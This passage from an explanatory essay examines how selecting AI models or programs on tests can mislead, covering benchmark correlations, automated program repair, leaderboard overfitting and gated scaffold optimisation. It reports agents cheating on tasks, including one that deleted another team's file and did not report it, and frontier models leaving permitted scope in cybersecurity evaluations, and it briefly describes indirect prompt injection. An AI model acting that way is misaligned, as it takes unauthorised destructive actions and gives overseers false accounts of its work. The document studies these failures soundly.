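The models that Ren and colleagues tested are now obsolete, and developers have since changed how they train for safety. *Safetywashing* recommends measuring the correlations again whenever training methods change. More recent data support some of the paper's findings. Wang's effective dimensionality for 12 benchmarks is consistent with one dominant factor in the scores, though the higher figure for 31 more varied benchmarks suggests that this factor explains less of the variation as the tests become more diverse. The Amsterdam finding on social bias also agrees with the 2024 results for most bias benchmarks.

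The best recent source on the behaviour of agents is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each of the 20 models tested is scored by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Two Google models of the same generation cheated more often, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

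Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, four open-weight models in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This run would have passed a test that checked only the free space.

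With 25 scenarios the estimates are imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but errors of that size cannot explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent. Anyone who chose among these 20 models by how many tasks they finish would run a large risk of picking one that often cheats. Choosing this way may even favour models that cheat, because undetected cheating counts as success and raises the score.

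The tracker doesn't show that cheating increases with capability. If anything, newer models cheat less. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, over three times the rate of Claude Opus 5.5. The models with the lowest rates also include some of the most capable. The common factor could explain this, or the developers with the most computing power may also spend the most on training against cheating. A buyer benefits either way, but the explanation matters to a developer, because selecting among its own models only on task success would not reproduce the effect of a separate effort against cheating.

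Safety properties do not always improve together. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Gemini 4 Neon on the tracker's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, as it did on cheating. But Faisal reports that the ranking flips for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these attacks. A company that used the cheating results as a general safety score could easily choose the wrong agent for reading email from strangers.

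Risk may rise even if the rate of bad behaviour stays constant. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked its cybersecurity evaluations for cheating, defined as leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. All the frontier models tested tried to cheat, although no instructions encouraged it, The Decoder reported in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An automatic monitor counted the cases and may have missed some. AISI warns that a more capable model that cheats equally often could do more harm, because its methods may work better and be harder to detect.

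### Reliability on easy questions

Strong models with similar accuracy on a single try can differ widely in how consistently they answer correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When required to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related versions, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4. Across all 18 models, the rate of solving a family at least once exceeded the rate of solving it consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

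Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right 88.5 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent accuracy the figure is 84.9, and at 98 per cent it is 92.2. Among the leaders, then, consistency looks largely like accuracy with the differences magnified, so selecting for accuracy should improve it. But a two-point difference in accuracy looks negligible in a ranking, while a 12-point difference in consistency could decide whether a company can leave the model to work unattended.

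The questions are also harder for models than easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. The 85.8 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday use.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less there than with text and symbols. The common factor is therefore limited even among abilities. A process that selected a model on mathematics and programming could be selecting mostly for reasoning, and would provide little evidence of whether the chosen model can read a sign in a photograph.

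### Which properties rise with capability

Knowledge and reasoning are the properties most likely to improve together. A model chosen with a modest set of knowledge and reasoning tests will usually also do well on similar tests it has not taken. Properties that depend on knowing the right answer, such as avoiding popular misconceptions, seem to improve with them. Dangerous knowledge also seems to increase with them, which is why the WMDP correlations are so strongly negative when scores are reversed so that higher means safer.

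Social bias has shown little correlation with capability. For habits of behaviour, the sign of the correlation appears to depend on what developers train for. Among the models of 2024, sycophancy grew with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks seemed to fall slightly. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, people attacked 24 models, and the success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The attacks were different from those of 2024, so these results do not prove that the correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability has changed sign, but they make the old figure a poor guide to current models. The security of generated code could count as either knowledge or habit, since a model may be able to avoid a flaw and still introduce it.

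All these correlations involve properties that people already know how to measure. Ren and colleagues left out several areas of safety, including hidden backdoors in models and the detection of unusual inputs, because no well-established benchmarks existed for them. A property that nobody has thought to test can't be included, and the tested properties may not be typical of those that people have missed.

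## The view that the remedy is a more complete test suite

Software engineers usually treat a blind spot as a fault in the test suite. A suite is a partial specification that states what a program should do for a handful of inputs. On this view, it hardly matters whether untested properties tend to rise or fall with tested ones, because the remedy either way is to write the missing tests.

Automated program repair provides unusually direct evidence about this view. A repair tool takes a program with a bug, generates many altered versions, and keeps one that passes all the tests. Researchers can then run that version on held-out tests or read its code to see what the tool changed.

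### How GenProg repairs a program

Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the best-known early tool, GenProg, in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009). It needs the program's source code, a few tests that the program passes, and at least one that it fails because of the bug. GenProg runs all the tests and records which statements (single instructions, such as an assignment or a loop) each one executes. It edits only statements that a failing test executed, and seldom those that the passing tests also executed, so its changes are concentrated in code that probably contains the bug.

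The later steps are as Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe them in *GenProg* (2012). The tool makes 40 candidates, each a copy of the program with random edits. An edit deletes a statement, swaps it with another, or inserts a statement copied from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg writes no new code, on the theory that a program missing a check in one place probably has a similar check in another. It compiles each candidate, runs the tests and calculates a score:

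score = (originally passing tests that still pass) + 10 × (originally failing tests that now pass)

Candidates that do not compile score zero and drop out. Among the rest, those with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Each pair of parents swaps part of its code to produce two children, and GenProg makes further random edits to parents and children to form the next 40 candidates. The search ends when a candidate passes every test, or after ten generations. GenProg then removes every edit that is not needed to pass the tests, which leaves a short patch.

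One of the 2009 examples is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers but never stops if the first is zero. The original program passes five tests and fails one, which gives it a score of 5. A candidate that simply prints the second number and stops passes the failing test, but it also gives 1029 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 1029, when the answer is 21. Even if it fails the other five tests, it scores 10, twice the original's score. GenProg ends the search only at a score of 15, so only those five tests prevent it from accepting a useless program.

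The web server nullhttpd did not check the length that a visitor declared for submitted data, so an attacker could declare a negative length and take control of the machine. Given six passing tests, including one that submitted data, GenProg fixed this by rerouting submissions through code elsewhere in the server that checked the length. When Weimer and colleagues left out the test that submitted data, GenProg closed the hole by disabling submissions altogether.

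Restoring a single test restored the feature, which is the strongest kind of support for the test-suite view. The same paper reports similar losses in a code formatter, which stopped handling one style of comment, and in a game, which stopped loading its players' saved preferences.

Le Goues and colleagues extended the work to 16 programs. GenProg found a repair in 77 per cent of trials, taking about six minutes on average, and the researchers judged the patches acceptable after reading them. Some patches also removed features, which they defended as often a legitimate response to a security hole. That is reasonable for an emergency fix that someone will review, but less reassuring if the tool installs its own patches.

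### Checking repairs with a second test suite

Smith, Barr and colleagues assembled 998 buggy programs for *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015) to find out how often repairs fail outside the tests that guided them. Students in an introductory course had written the programs for six assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

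Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. The researchers produced the other mostly with KLEE, a tool that finds inputs to exercise each branch of a program, and made sure it covered every branch of the instructor's solution. One suite could guide the repair while the other served as held-out tests.

The main experiment used the 778 programs that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, a simpler tool that tries single random edits, each made 62,240 attempts, using four sizes of test suite and 20 random seeds for every program. GenProg patched 59.9 per cent of the programs at least once and TrpAutoRepair 57.1 per cent.

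A patch from GenProg or TrpAutoRepair counted only if it passed every test used for the repair. The median patch from each tool passed 75 per cent of the held-out tests. The mean pass rate on those tests was 68.7 per cent for GenProg and 72.1 per cent for TrpAutoRepair.

A score of 75 per cent could still be an improvement on the buggy original, so Smith and colleagues also compared each program before and after repair. TrpAutoRepair did worse on programs that were better to begin with, and often made nearly correct programs less correct. GenProg's trend line showed a net loss for programs that had passed fewer than 75 per cent of the repair tests, and almost no gain above that. So although every accepted patch passed all the visible tests, selecting patches this way brought little or no average benefit on the hidden tests.

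The tools' patches passed more held-out tests when the tools had the instructor's full suite than when they had only a quarter, a half or three quarters of it. This trend is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the suite explains little of the variation among patches.

The origin of the tests had a larger effect. Smith and colleagues swapped the two suites, using the KLEE tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to evaluate it. The patches generalised much worse, even though the KLEE suite covered every branch of a correct solution. The swap also changed the evaluation tests, so part of the gap may arise because the instructor's tests were harder to pass.

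One student's median program, for example, failed only when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. GenProg repaired it using the KLEE tests, and different random seeds led to different patches.

| Version | KLEE tests passed (used for repair) | Instructor's tests passed (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's program | 5 of 6 | 6 of 7 |
| GenProg patch A | 6 of 6 | 5 of 7 |
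| GenProg patch B | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |

Patch A fixes the fault but breaks two cases that had worked. Patch B is correct for any three numbers. Both have the maximum score, so GenProg would have delivered whichever it found first.

The students had worked under similar conditions. An automatic grader showed them how many of the instructor's tests each submission passed, but not what the tests were, and their grades depended on that number. Their final programs often failed held-out tests too, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students and the tools. The students had read the assignment, so the tools' lack of access to it cannot fully explain the failures.

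Two easier remedies did not work. Removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches did not change their results on held-out tests. Combining several patches for the same bug and taking the most common output gave at best a negligible improvement, because the patches tended to fail in the same places.

### Repair by deletion

Small student exercises may be a poor guide to large programs with years of accumulated tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined patches for widely used C software, including the PHP language and the libtiff image library. Three tools generated the patches, namely GenProg, RSRepair (also called TrpAutoRepair) and AE. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs.

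| Tool | Patches examined | Passed the repair tests when rerun properly | Correct | Passed, but equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed two bugs in total. Qi and colleagues wrote new tests that exposed the faults in the patches that passed but were wrong, so their judgment does not rest only on reading the code.

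Nearly all the passing patches were equivalent to deleting a single statement or block, or returning early from a function. Typically, only one test exercised the faulty feature, so deleting the code made that test pass without causing others to fail. Some of the patched programs could no longer do ordinary tasks, such as decompressing a non-empty file.

Some patches also introduced security flaws. In libtiff, a check meant to prevent an integer overflow (a number growing too large for its storage) sometimes rejected valid input. One test exposed this error, but no test required the check to catch a real overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened a known vulnerability that could let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Patches for a bug in another program similarly removed a check against buffer overflows, in which data spills into neighbouring memory.

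These cases fit the view that selection sacrifices untested properties, but only because deletion was an available edit and happened to raise the score. In nullhttpd, deletion closed a security hole by removing the feature that contained it. Deletion can improve or harm security, depending on whether the deleted code was a weakness or a defence.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much the more elaborate tools added. Kali deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs, and correct patches for three. AE matched those totals, while GenProg, which uses evolutionary search, did worse, with passing patches for 18 bugs and correct ones for two.

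Qi and colleagues then tried this remedy. They corrected the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, and reran GenProg on each bug for which it had produced one. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all incorrect. After they added two more tests to catch those, GenProg found no patches.

The suite usefully stopped the tool from installing a patch that reopened a security hole. But better tests can only help select among the candidates that a search produces, and GenProg's search seldom included a correct one. Another tool, SPR, could in principle construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could do so for only three of those 20. The score also gave the search little guidance, because most bugs had a single failing test and so there was usually no intermediate score between an unrepaired program and a finished one.

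### Executing code and checking it

Almost three quarters of GenProg's reported patches failed even the tests that were supposed to have approved them. The main reason was a weak oracle. Of libtiff's 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and ignored the image it had produced. GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that gave wrong output on those very tests. (PHP had a different fault. The test harness ran its test script with the patched version of PHP, so a patch that crashed the script could register as a pass. That is closer to a candidate altering its own score than to a blind spot.)

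Coverage, the usual measure of a suite's completeness, is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. It does not detect this problem, because libtiff's scripts would have had the same coverage with no check on the output.

Mutation testing is a stricter measure. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" changed to "greater than". It then runs the suite on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has detected the fault. The mutation score is the share of mutants detected. If the tests execute a line but never check it, that line's mutants go undetected.

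Patch B of the median program, for example, makes seven checks before it defaults to returning the third number. Three are for equal numbers, and four are for orderings that put the first or second number in the middle. Deleting one check at a time gives seven mutants. Five are real faults, and the other two still return the right answer for every input, so no test could detect them.

| Test suite | Lines of patch B executed | Faults detected |
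|---|---|---|
| KLEE tests | All | 2 of 5 |
| Instructor's tests | All | 4 of 5 |
| Both suites | All | 5 of 5 |

The two suites have equal coverage, but the KLEE tests miss three faults, more than half of the total, including both of the orderings that patch A broke. Running this analysis beforehand would have shown that the suite could not detect faults in those cases.

The comparison is especially relevant to automated selection because mutation tools and repair tools make similar edits. All of Kali's edits (deleting code, forcing a condition to be true or false, returning early) could serve as mutations. If a suite misses such an edit when a mutation tool makes it, the suite will also miss it when a repair tool makes it in search of a higher score.

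Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time and human effort, since the suite may have to run thousands of times and people have to sort out the mutants that behave exactly like the original. It also can't detect missing code, because mutants are altered versions of existing code. It can show that the tests would miss a broken password check, but not that a program without a password check needs one.

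### Generating the missing tests automatically

A tool could generate tests when writing them by hand is too slow. Such tools are good at finding inputs that reach new parts of a program, but they also need an oracle, a way to decide whether the program's behavior is correct. The usual choice is to record the program's current behavior and treat that as correct.

*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty using the example of a calculator that adds correctly except when the first number is 10, in which case it subtracts. From the input (5, 5), a generator produces a useful test that expects 10, but from (10, 8) it produces a test that expects 2. A correct repair will fail the second test, so a tool whose repairs must pass every generated test will preserve the bug.

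The researchers designed two ways around this and tried them on 224 real bugs in four Java projects from the Defects4J collection. One method collects several patches that pass the original suite and picks the one that fails the fewest generated tests. The other adds generated tests one at a time and discards any that leaves the repair tool unable to find a patch, on the theory that such a test probably contradicts the human-written ones.

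The first method used jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, which could patch 27 of the bugs. The generated tests led to a different patch in 615 of 810 runs, but they never turned a wrong patch into a right one. jGenProg alone had correctly repaired five bugs, but with the generated tests, only 91 of 150 runs on those five produced a correct patch. Choosing the patch that changes least can leave part of the bug in place.

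The second method used Nopol, which repairs faulty conditions by solving for an expression that satisfies the tests. It patched 42 of the bugs, three of them correctly. Generated tests changed its patches in more than half of the runs and led to one new correct repair. In that case, Nopol had originally added a condition that could never be true together with the one it guarded. The extra tests ruled this out, and 21 of 30 runs produced a condition equivalent to the developers' fix.

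A sequel, *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018), explains the poor results by separating two ways a patch can be wrong. It may break something that used to work, or it may fix the bug for only some inputs. The generated tests use the unpatched program's behaviour as their oracle, so they can catch new breakage where the program already worked, but they record the fault as correct where it didn't.

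The results are consistent with this explanation. The second method reduced new breakage for 16 of the 19 bugs where it was a problem, but did little for incomplete fixes. Generated tests therefore help preserve a property the program already has, but tests that record current behaviour will not secure a program that has never been secure.

### Weak and over-strict tests in coding benchmarks

The designers of a coding benchmark have an advantage over someone repairing a live program, because they usually have a correct solution to each task. They can run it on as many inputs as they like and use its outputs as the expected answers. EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues presented in 2023, did this for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that developers then used widely to compare models. It increased the number of tests about 80-fold. Measured pass rates fell by up to 29 per cent,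 and two open models that had ranked below ChatGPT moved above it. Those models are now obsolete, but the change in ranking shows that having too few tests had affected which model a buyer would choose, as well as the models' scores.

SWE-bench gave agents the harder task of resolving real problem reports from open-source Python projects. It evaluates a patch mainly with the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Developers write such tests to confirm one solution, which they have also read, rather than to catch every wrong one. *UTBoost* (2025) generated additional tests and found 345 patches that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes. The corrections affected 24.4 per cent of leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 human-screened tasks.

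In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked whether patches that pass the tests are good enough to use. Maintainers of three of the projects reviewed patches by AI agents as if deciding whether to accept them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some human patches that the projects had accepted. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure may not hold for current ones. The agents also had no chance to revise their patches after comments, as a human contributor would.

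Some of the rejected patches did not work or broke other code, and more tests could have caught those. Others worked but were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those problems are much harder to test for, and adding more functional tests will not catch them. Functional tests don't check security either, but other benchmarks now include security tests.

Stricter tests can reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its models often failed them, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 59 per cent of them. These tasks were the most likely to be faulty, so the rate across the whole benchmark must be lower. Many tests required details of the developers' solution that the task description never mentioned, such as a function name, or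 checked for features that it had not requested. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Selecting on such a benchmark will favour candidates that happen to guess, or remember, what the original developers did.

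## The view that the remedy is less selection on the same tests

Even a much improved test suite is a finite sample of the situations a candidate will meet, and some candidates do well on the sample by luck. On the statistical view, every suite therefore becomes misleading once a process has compared enough candidates on it. The remedy is to compare fewer candidates, reveal less about their scores, and keep some tests out of the selection process.

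Suppose that 100 programs would each pass 80 per cent of all the tests anyone could write, and a developer runs them on 400 of those tests. Luck typically moves each score by about 2 percentage points. If the programs' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 5 points too high (2.51 × 2), at 85 per cent. With 1,000 programs, it would be about 86.5 per cent. With 100 programs and 40,000 tests, it would be only about 80.5 per cent.

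All the programs are equally good, so this developer's only loss is a realistic idea of the winner's quality. Selection can do more damage when a process keeps adjusting its candidates to raise the score.

### Over-fitting in model selection

Most learning algorithms have hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as how closely a model should follow its training examples. Developers usually try many values and keep the ones that score best on validation data. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that this choice can overfit just as training can, so that the settings fit chance patterns in the validation data more than the problem itself.

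In one experiment, they used artificial data so they could estimate each model's true error. They generated 1,000 data sets of only 64 examples and tuned a classifier on each, step by step, to reduce its error in four-fold cross-validation. (This method divides the examples into four parts, trains on three and tests on the fourth, and repeats until each part has served as the test.) On average, the cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. Stopping early would therefore have produced a model with lower true error, even though its cross-validation error would have been higher.

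Cawley and Talbot also compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard benchmarks. The simple version has one setting for its sensitivity to differences between examples, while the flexible version has a separate setting for each input variable. If these separate settings are all equal, the flexible version is identical to the simple one, so with ideal settings it could never do worse. The table shows results for three of the benchmarks. The selection score is the total squared error from cross-validation, so lower is better.

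| Benchmark | Training examples | Inputs | Selection score, simple → flexible | Test error, simple → flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 170 | 13 | 42.6 → 37.0 | 16.7% → 22.8% |
| Waveform | 400 | 21 | 61.7 → 56.4 | 9.8% → 11.8% |
| Image | 1,300 | 18 | 74.1 → 44.5 | 3.0% → 2.2% |

On the heart data, the flexible version had the better selection score but made over a third more errors on new examples. The simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the 13 benchmarks, while the flexible version did significantly better only on the image data. These data sets are small by current standards, and Cawley and Talbot expect the problem to be worst when there are few examples and many settings.

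They argue that random variation in a score can matter more for selection than systematic error. If a test overstates every candidate's score by 10 points, the best candidate still ranks first, but a poor one may rank first if the scores are right on average but vary widely from sample to sample.

Selection can also distort the final evaluation. In some studies, researchers chose the settings using all their data before splitting it into training and test sets. When Cawley and Talbot tried this, error rates looked lower on all 13 benchmarks, by 1.2 points on the breast cancer benchmark. Competing algorithms often differ by no more than that. Another common shortcut understated error the most for the least reliable selection methods. The solution is to repeat the whole selection separately within each training split, so that the test examples have no influence on the choice.

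### The Ladder

Testing more candidates adds little error if developers fix all the candidates before testing any of them. By a standard bound, with 4,000 test questions there is at least a 95 per cent chance that all of 1,000 scores are within 3.6 points of their true values. For a million candidates, the margin is only 4.7 points. But the bound does not apply when earlier scores influence later candidates, as they do in any loop.

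In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) illustrate this with an attack on a prediction contest's leaderboard. The public score counts 4,000 of the contest's yes-or-no questions, whose answers are hidden. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that got at least half right, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each of these submissions is slightly more accurate than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After 1,000 submissions, the combined answers should score about 61 per cent. The attacker would still get 50 per cent on new questions, having learned nothing about the subject.

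Blum and Hardt's defence is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the last. The Ladder works as follows:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden answers.
2. If it beats the published best by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

With a margin of one percentage point, five submissions might produce these results:

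| Submission | Actual score | Score needed | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | Any | 76 |
| 2 | 76.4 | Above 77 | 76 |
| 3 | 77.4 | Above 77 | 77 |
| 4 | 77.9 | Above 78 | 77 |
| 5 | 78.6 | Above 78 | 79 |

The participant can't tell whether submission 2 was better or worse than submission 1, so they can't build on small differences that may be luck. The published score can also rise only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. This greatly limits how many different feedback histories a participant could see, and therefore how many candidates the feedback could lead them to build. Blum and Hardt apply the standard bound to all those candidates at once.

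For k submissions and n test questions, the possible error in the published best grows at most in proportion to:

Ladder: (log k ÷ n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack produces an error that grows in proportion to:

√(k ÷ n)

Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first quantity by 1.26 and the second by 10. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had earlier studied the harder problem of giving every candidate an accurate score. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can do that for many more than n² candidates when each may depend on earlier scores. The Ladder avoids this limit by guaranteeing an accurate score only for the best candidate so far, which is all a selection process needs.

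The margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt offer a version of the Ladder that sets it automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. This version largely withstood their attack. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the ranking hardly changed. Contestants had not overfitted much, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already sound, but it shows little about how often the Ladder is needed.

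The protection weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for this case, but the number of test questions it requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel searches that exchange results are like a participant with several accounts, so they should share a single Ladder.

### Heavy reuse in practice

Image-recognition researchers tuned their models on the same public test images for almost a decade, apparently with little harm. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set to find out how much of the progress was real. They took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels under similar instructions. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the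 best model falling from 82.9 per cent to 72.2.

The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones, although they came after the most tuning on the old images. If overfitting had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, so retention, the share of a gain on the tests used for selection that carries over to held-out tests, was about 110 per cent. The ranking also barely changed, and the leader on the old test finished within a tenth of a point of the leader on the new one.

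Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were a little harder. When they used the photographs that workers had most often matched to their labels, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. They can't rule out a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount, but that wouldn't be a problem for a process that only picks the top scorer.

Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because the platform usually splits each test set at random into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part, and scores on the private part determine the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). The largest had about 35,000 submissions. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was under 2 points,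 and either score was about equally likely to be higher. Five contests had larger gaps. One of these had a non-random split, and the other four had very little test data, such as 90 public examples or recordings from only seven people.

The top 10 per cent of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, with large gaps more common than chance alone would explain. In the biggest contests, however, the effect was only about one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a test set of at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable precaution.

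Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reuse did so little damage. Researchers may pay attention only to clear improvements, which has the same effect as the Ladder. Their models may also be so alike that comparing many of them is like comparing a few. The size of the test set also helps, because with the 50,000 images of the original ImageNet test, the best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 0.6 percentage points above its true accuracy.

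An automated loop may have none of these advantages. It can act on every small rise in the score, generate candidates that no researcher would have submitted, and select among them using only a few dozen tests. The ImageNet and Kaggle results are therefore good evidence that reusing tests is often harmless, but they give only weak support for repeatedly using the same 40 tasks to select a coding agent.

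### The best of many AI-written programs

Travis Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, found a case where selection on a very small benchmark went wrong. The language model GLM-4.7 wrote programs to find motifs, the short recurring DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. A proxy benchmark with synthetic data for 15 proteins gave each program a quick score. Smith also tested the programs on real DNA for 53 proteins, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

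Most of the paper is about agents that revise a program over many rounds. For comparison, Smith also collected two pools of programs that the model wrote in a single attempt, without feedback. The model wrote one pool from a long prompt that required it to state hypotheses and predictions, and the other from a prompt without those requirements. Smith compared the proxy and real-data scores of 114 programs from the first pool and 83 from the second.

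Smith then simulated selection from each pool by drawing N programs at random, keeping the one with the highest proxy score and recording how well it did on real DNA. Smith's figure plots the average of 5,000 trials for each N. For the long-prompt pool, the average falls as N grows. The two scores agreed fairly well for most programs, but the program with the highest proxy score was pathological and did badly on real DNA. The second pool had no such program, and its average rises with N and levels off.

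A single program can produce a decline like this, because it wins whenever it is drawn. If the simulation draws without repeats, that happens in 13 per cent of trials at N = 15, 44 per cent at N = 50, and every trial at N = 114. If the pathological program scores 0.65 on real DNA and the other winners average 0.85, the average for selected programs would be about 0.82 at N = 15, 0.76 at N = 50 and 0.65 at N = 114. Running 5,000 trials smooths the curve but adds no new programs, so the evidence for the decline may depend on one program.

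The result shows that selection can cause harm without iteration, since none of these programs had been adjusted to raise its score. It doesn't show how common pathological candidates are, because it comes from one author, one language model and one task, and only one of the two pools contained such a candidate.

It is also unclear whether the failure was bad luck or a blind spot. The proxy was smaller than the final test and, unlike it, used synthetic data. If the pathological program exploited something peculiar to the synthetic data, it could have scored just as well on a held-out test of another 15 synthetic proteins and gone undetected. Smith's loops are ambiguous in the same way. In one, the score on real DNA rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 while the proxy score kept rising.

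Comparing fewer programs would have reduced the risk, but it would also have lowered the expected best proxy score. Single attempts without the long prompt averaged 0.78 on the proxy, while the best of 15 could be expected to reach about 0.85, which seven of the ten loop designs failed to beat. Smith therefore recommends using computing power for more attempts and for selection. However, the single attempt that scored highest on real DNA (0.876) scored only 0.802 on the proxy, so selecting more heavily on the proxy would probably have missed it.

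### Gate tasks

*Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system that keeps three groups of tasks separate. The system improves the scaffold of an agent that repairs security vulnerabilities. A second model, called the optimizer, reads records of the agent's attempts and proposes edits to the agent's instructions, tools and other controls.

| Tasks | Number | Purpose | What the optimizer sees |
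|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 153 | Suggest edits | Full records of the attempts |
| Gate | 40 | Accept or reject edits | Summary statistics and error messages from new tools |
| Evaluation | 294, in three benchmarks | Measure the final scaffold | Nothing |

In each round, the optimizer proposes two plans for revising the scaffold. The current scaffold and both revised versions attempt the gate tasks several times. To be accepted, the higher-scoring plan must pass two tests. It must first show a gain that would arise by chance no more than 30 per cent of the time if the plan had no effect. The system then repeats the comparison with fresh attempts and a stricter limit of 10 per cent. The repeat is necessary because a plan chosen for its higher score is usually not as good as that score suggests.

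The gate rejected 17 of 22 rounds in the runs for two versions of Google's Gemma 4 model. Some of the rejected plans would have done serious damage, including five that lowered the success rate on the gate tasks by more than 30 points. For the larger model, the final scaffold raised the success rate from 45.5 to 77.7 per cent on SEC-bench, the largest of the three evaluation benchmarks, and also produced significant gains on the other two.

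The acceptance rule is fairly lenient. Even if every plan were useless, about 5 per cent of rounds would pass both stages, so a run of 12 rounds would accept at least one plan almost half the time. But chance is unlikely to explain the edits that Lbath and colleagues accepted for the two Gemma models, since these raised success on the fresh attempts by 12 to 32.5 points.

A more serious weakness is that the gate uses the same 40 tasks in every round. Fresh attempts protect against luck in the agent's behaviour, but not against edits that happen to suit those tasks. The optimizer also receives the measured gain of rejected plans, which the Ladder would hide. Five of the seven software projects in the gate also appear in SEC-bench, so SEC-bench is not a fully independent check. Gains on the other two benchmarks, which are fully independent, are better evidence that the edits work more widely.

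### Held-out tests of the same property

Keeping tests separate can't reveal a property that none of them measures. The basic oracle in these repair benchmarks accepts a patch if the program builds and the known attack no longer triggers the fault. Lbath and colleagues add stricter checks during training, and some benchmarks also run the project's own tests. But a patch that stops the attack by disabling a feature can still pass in training, at the gate and in the final evaluation if nothing checks that feature. GenProg's patch for nullhttpd, which disabled data submissions, would have passed any number of held-out tests that did not submit data.

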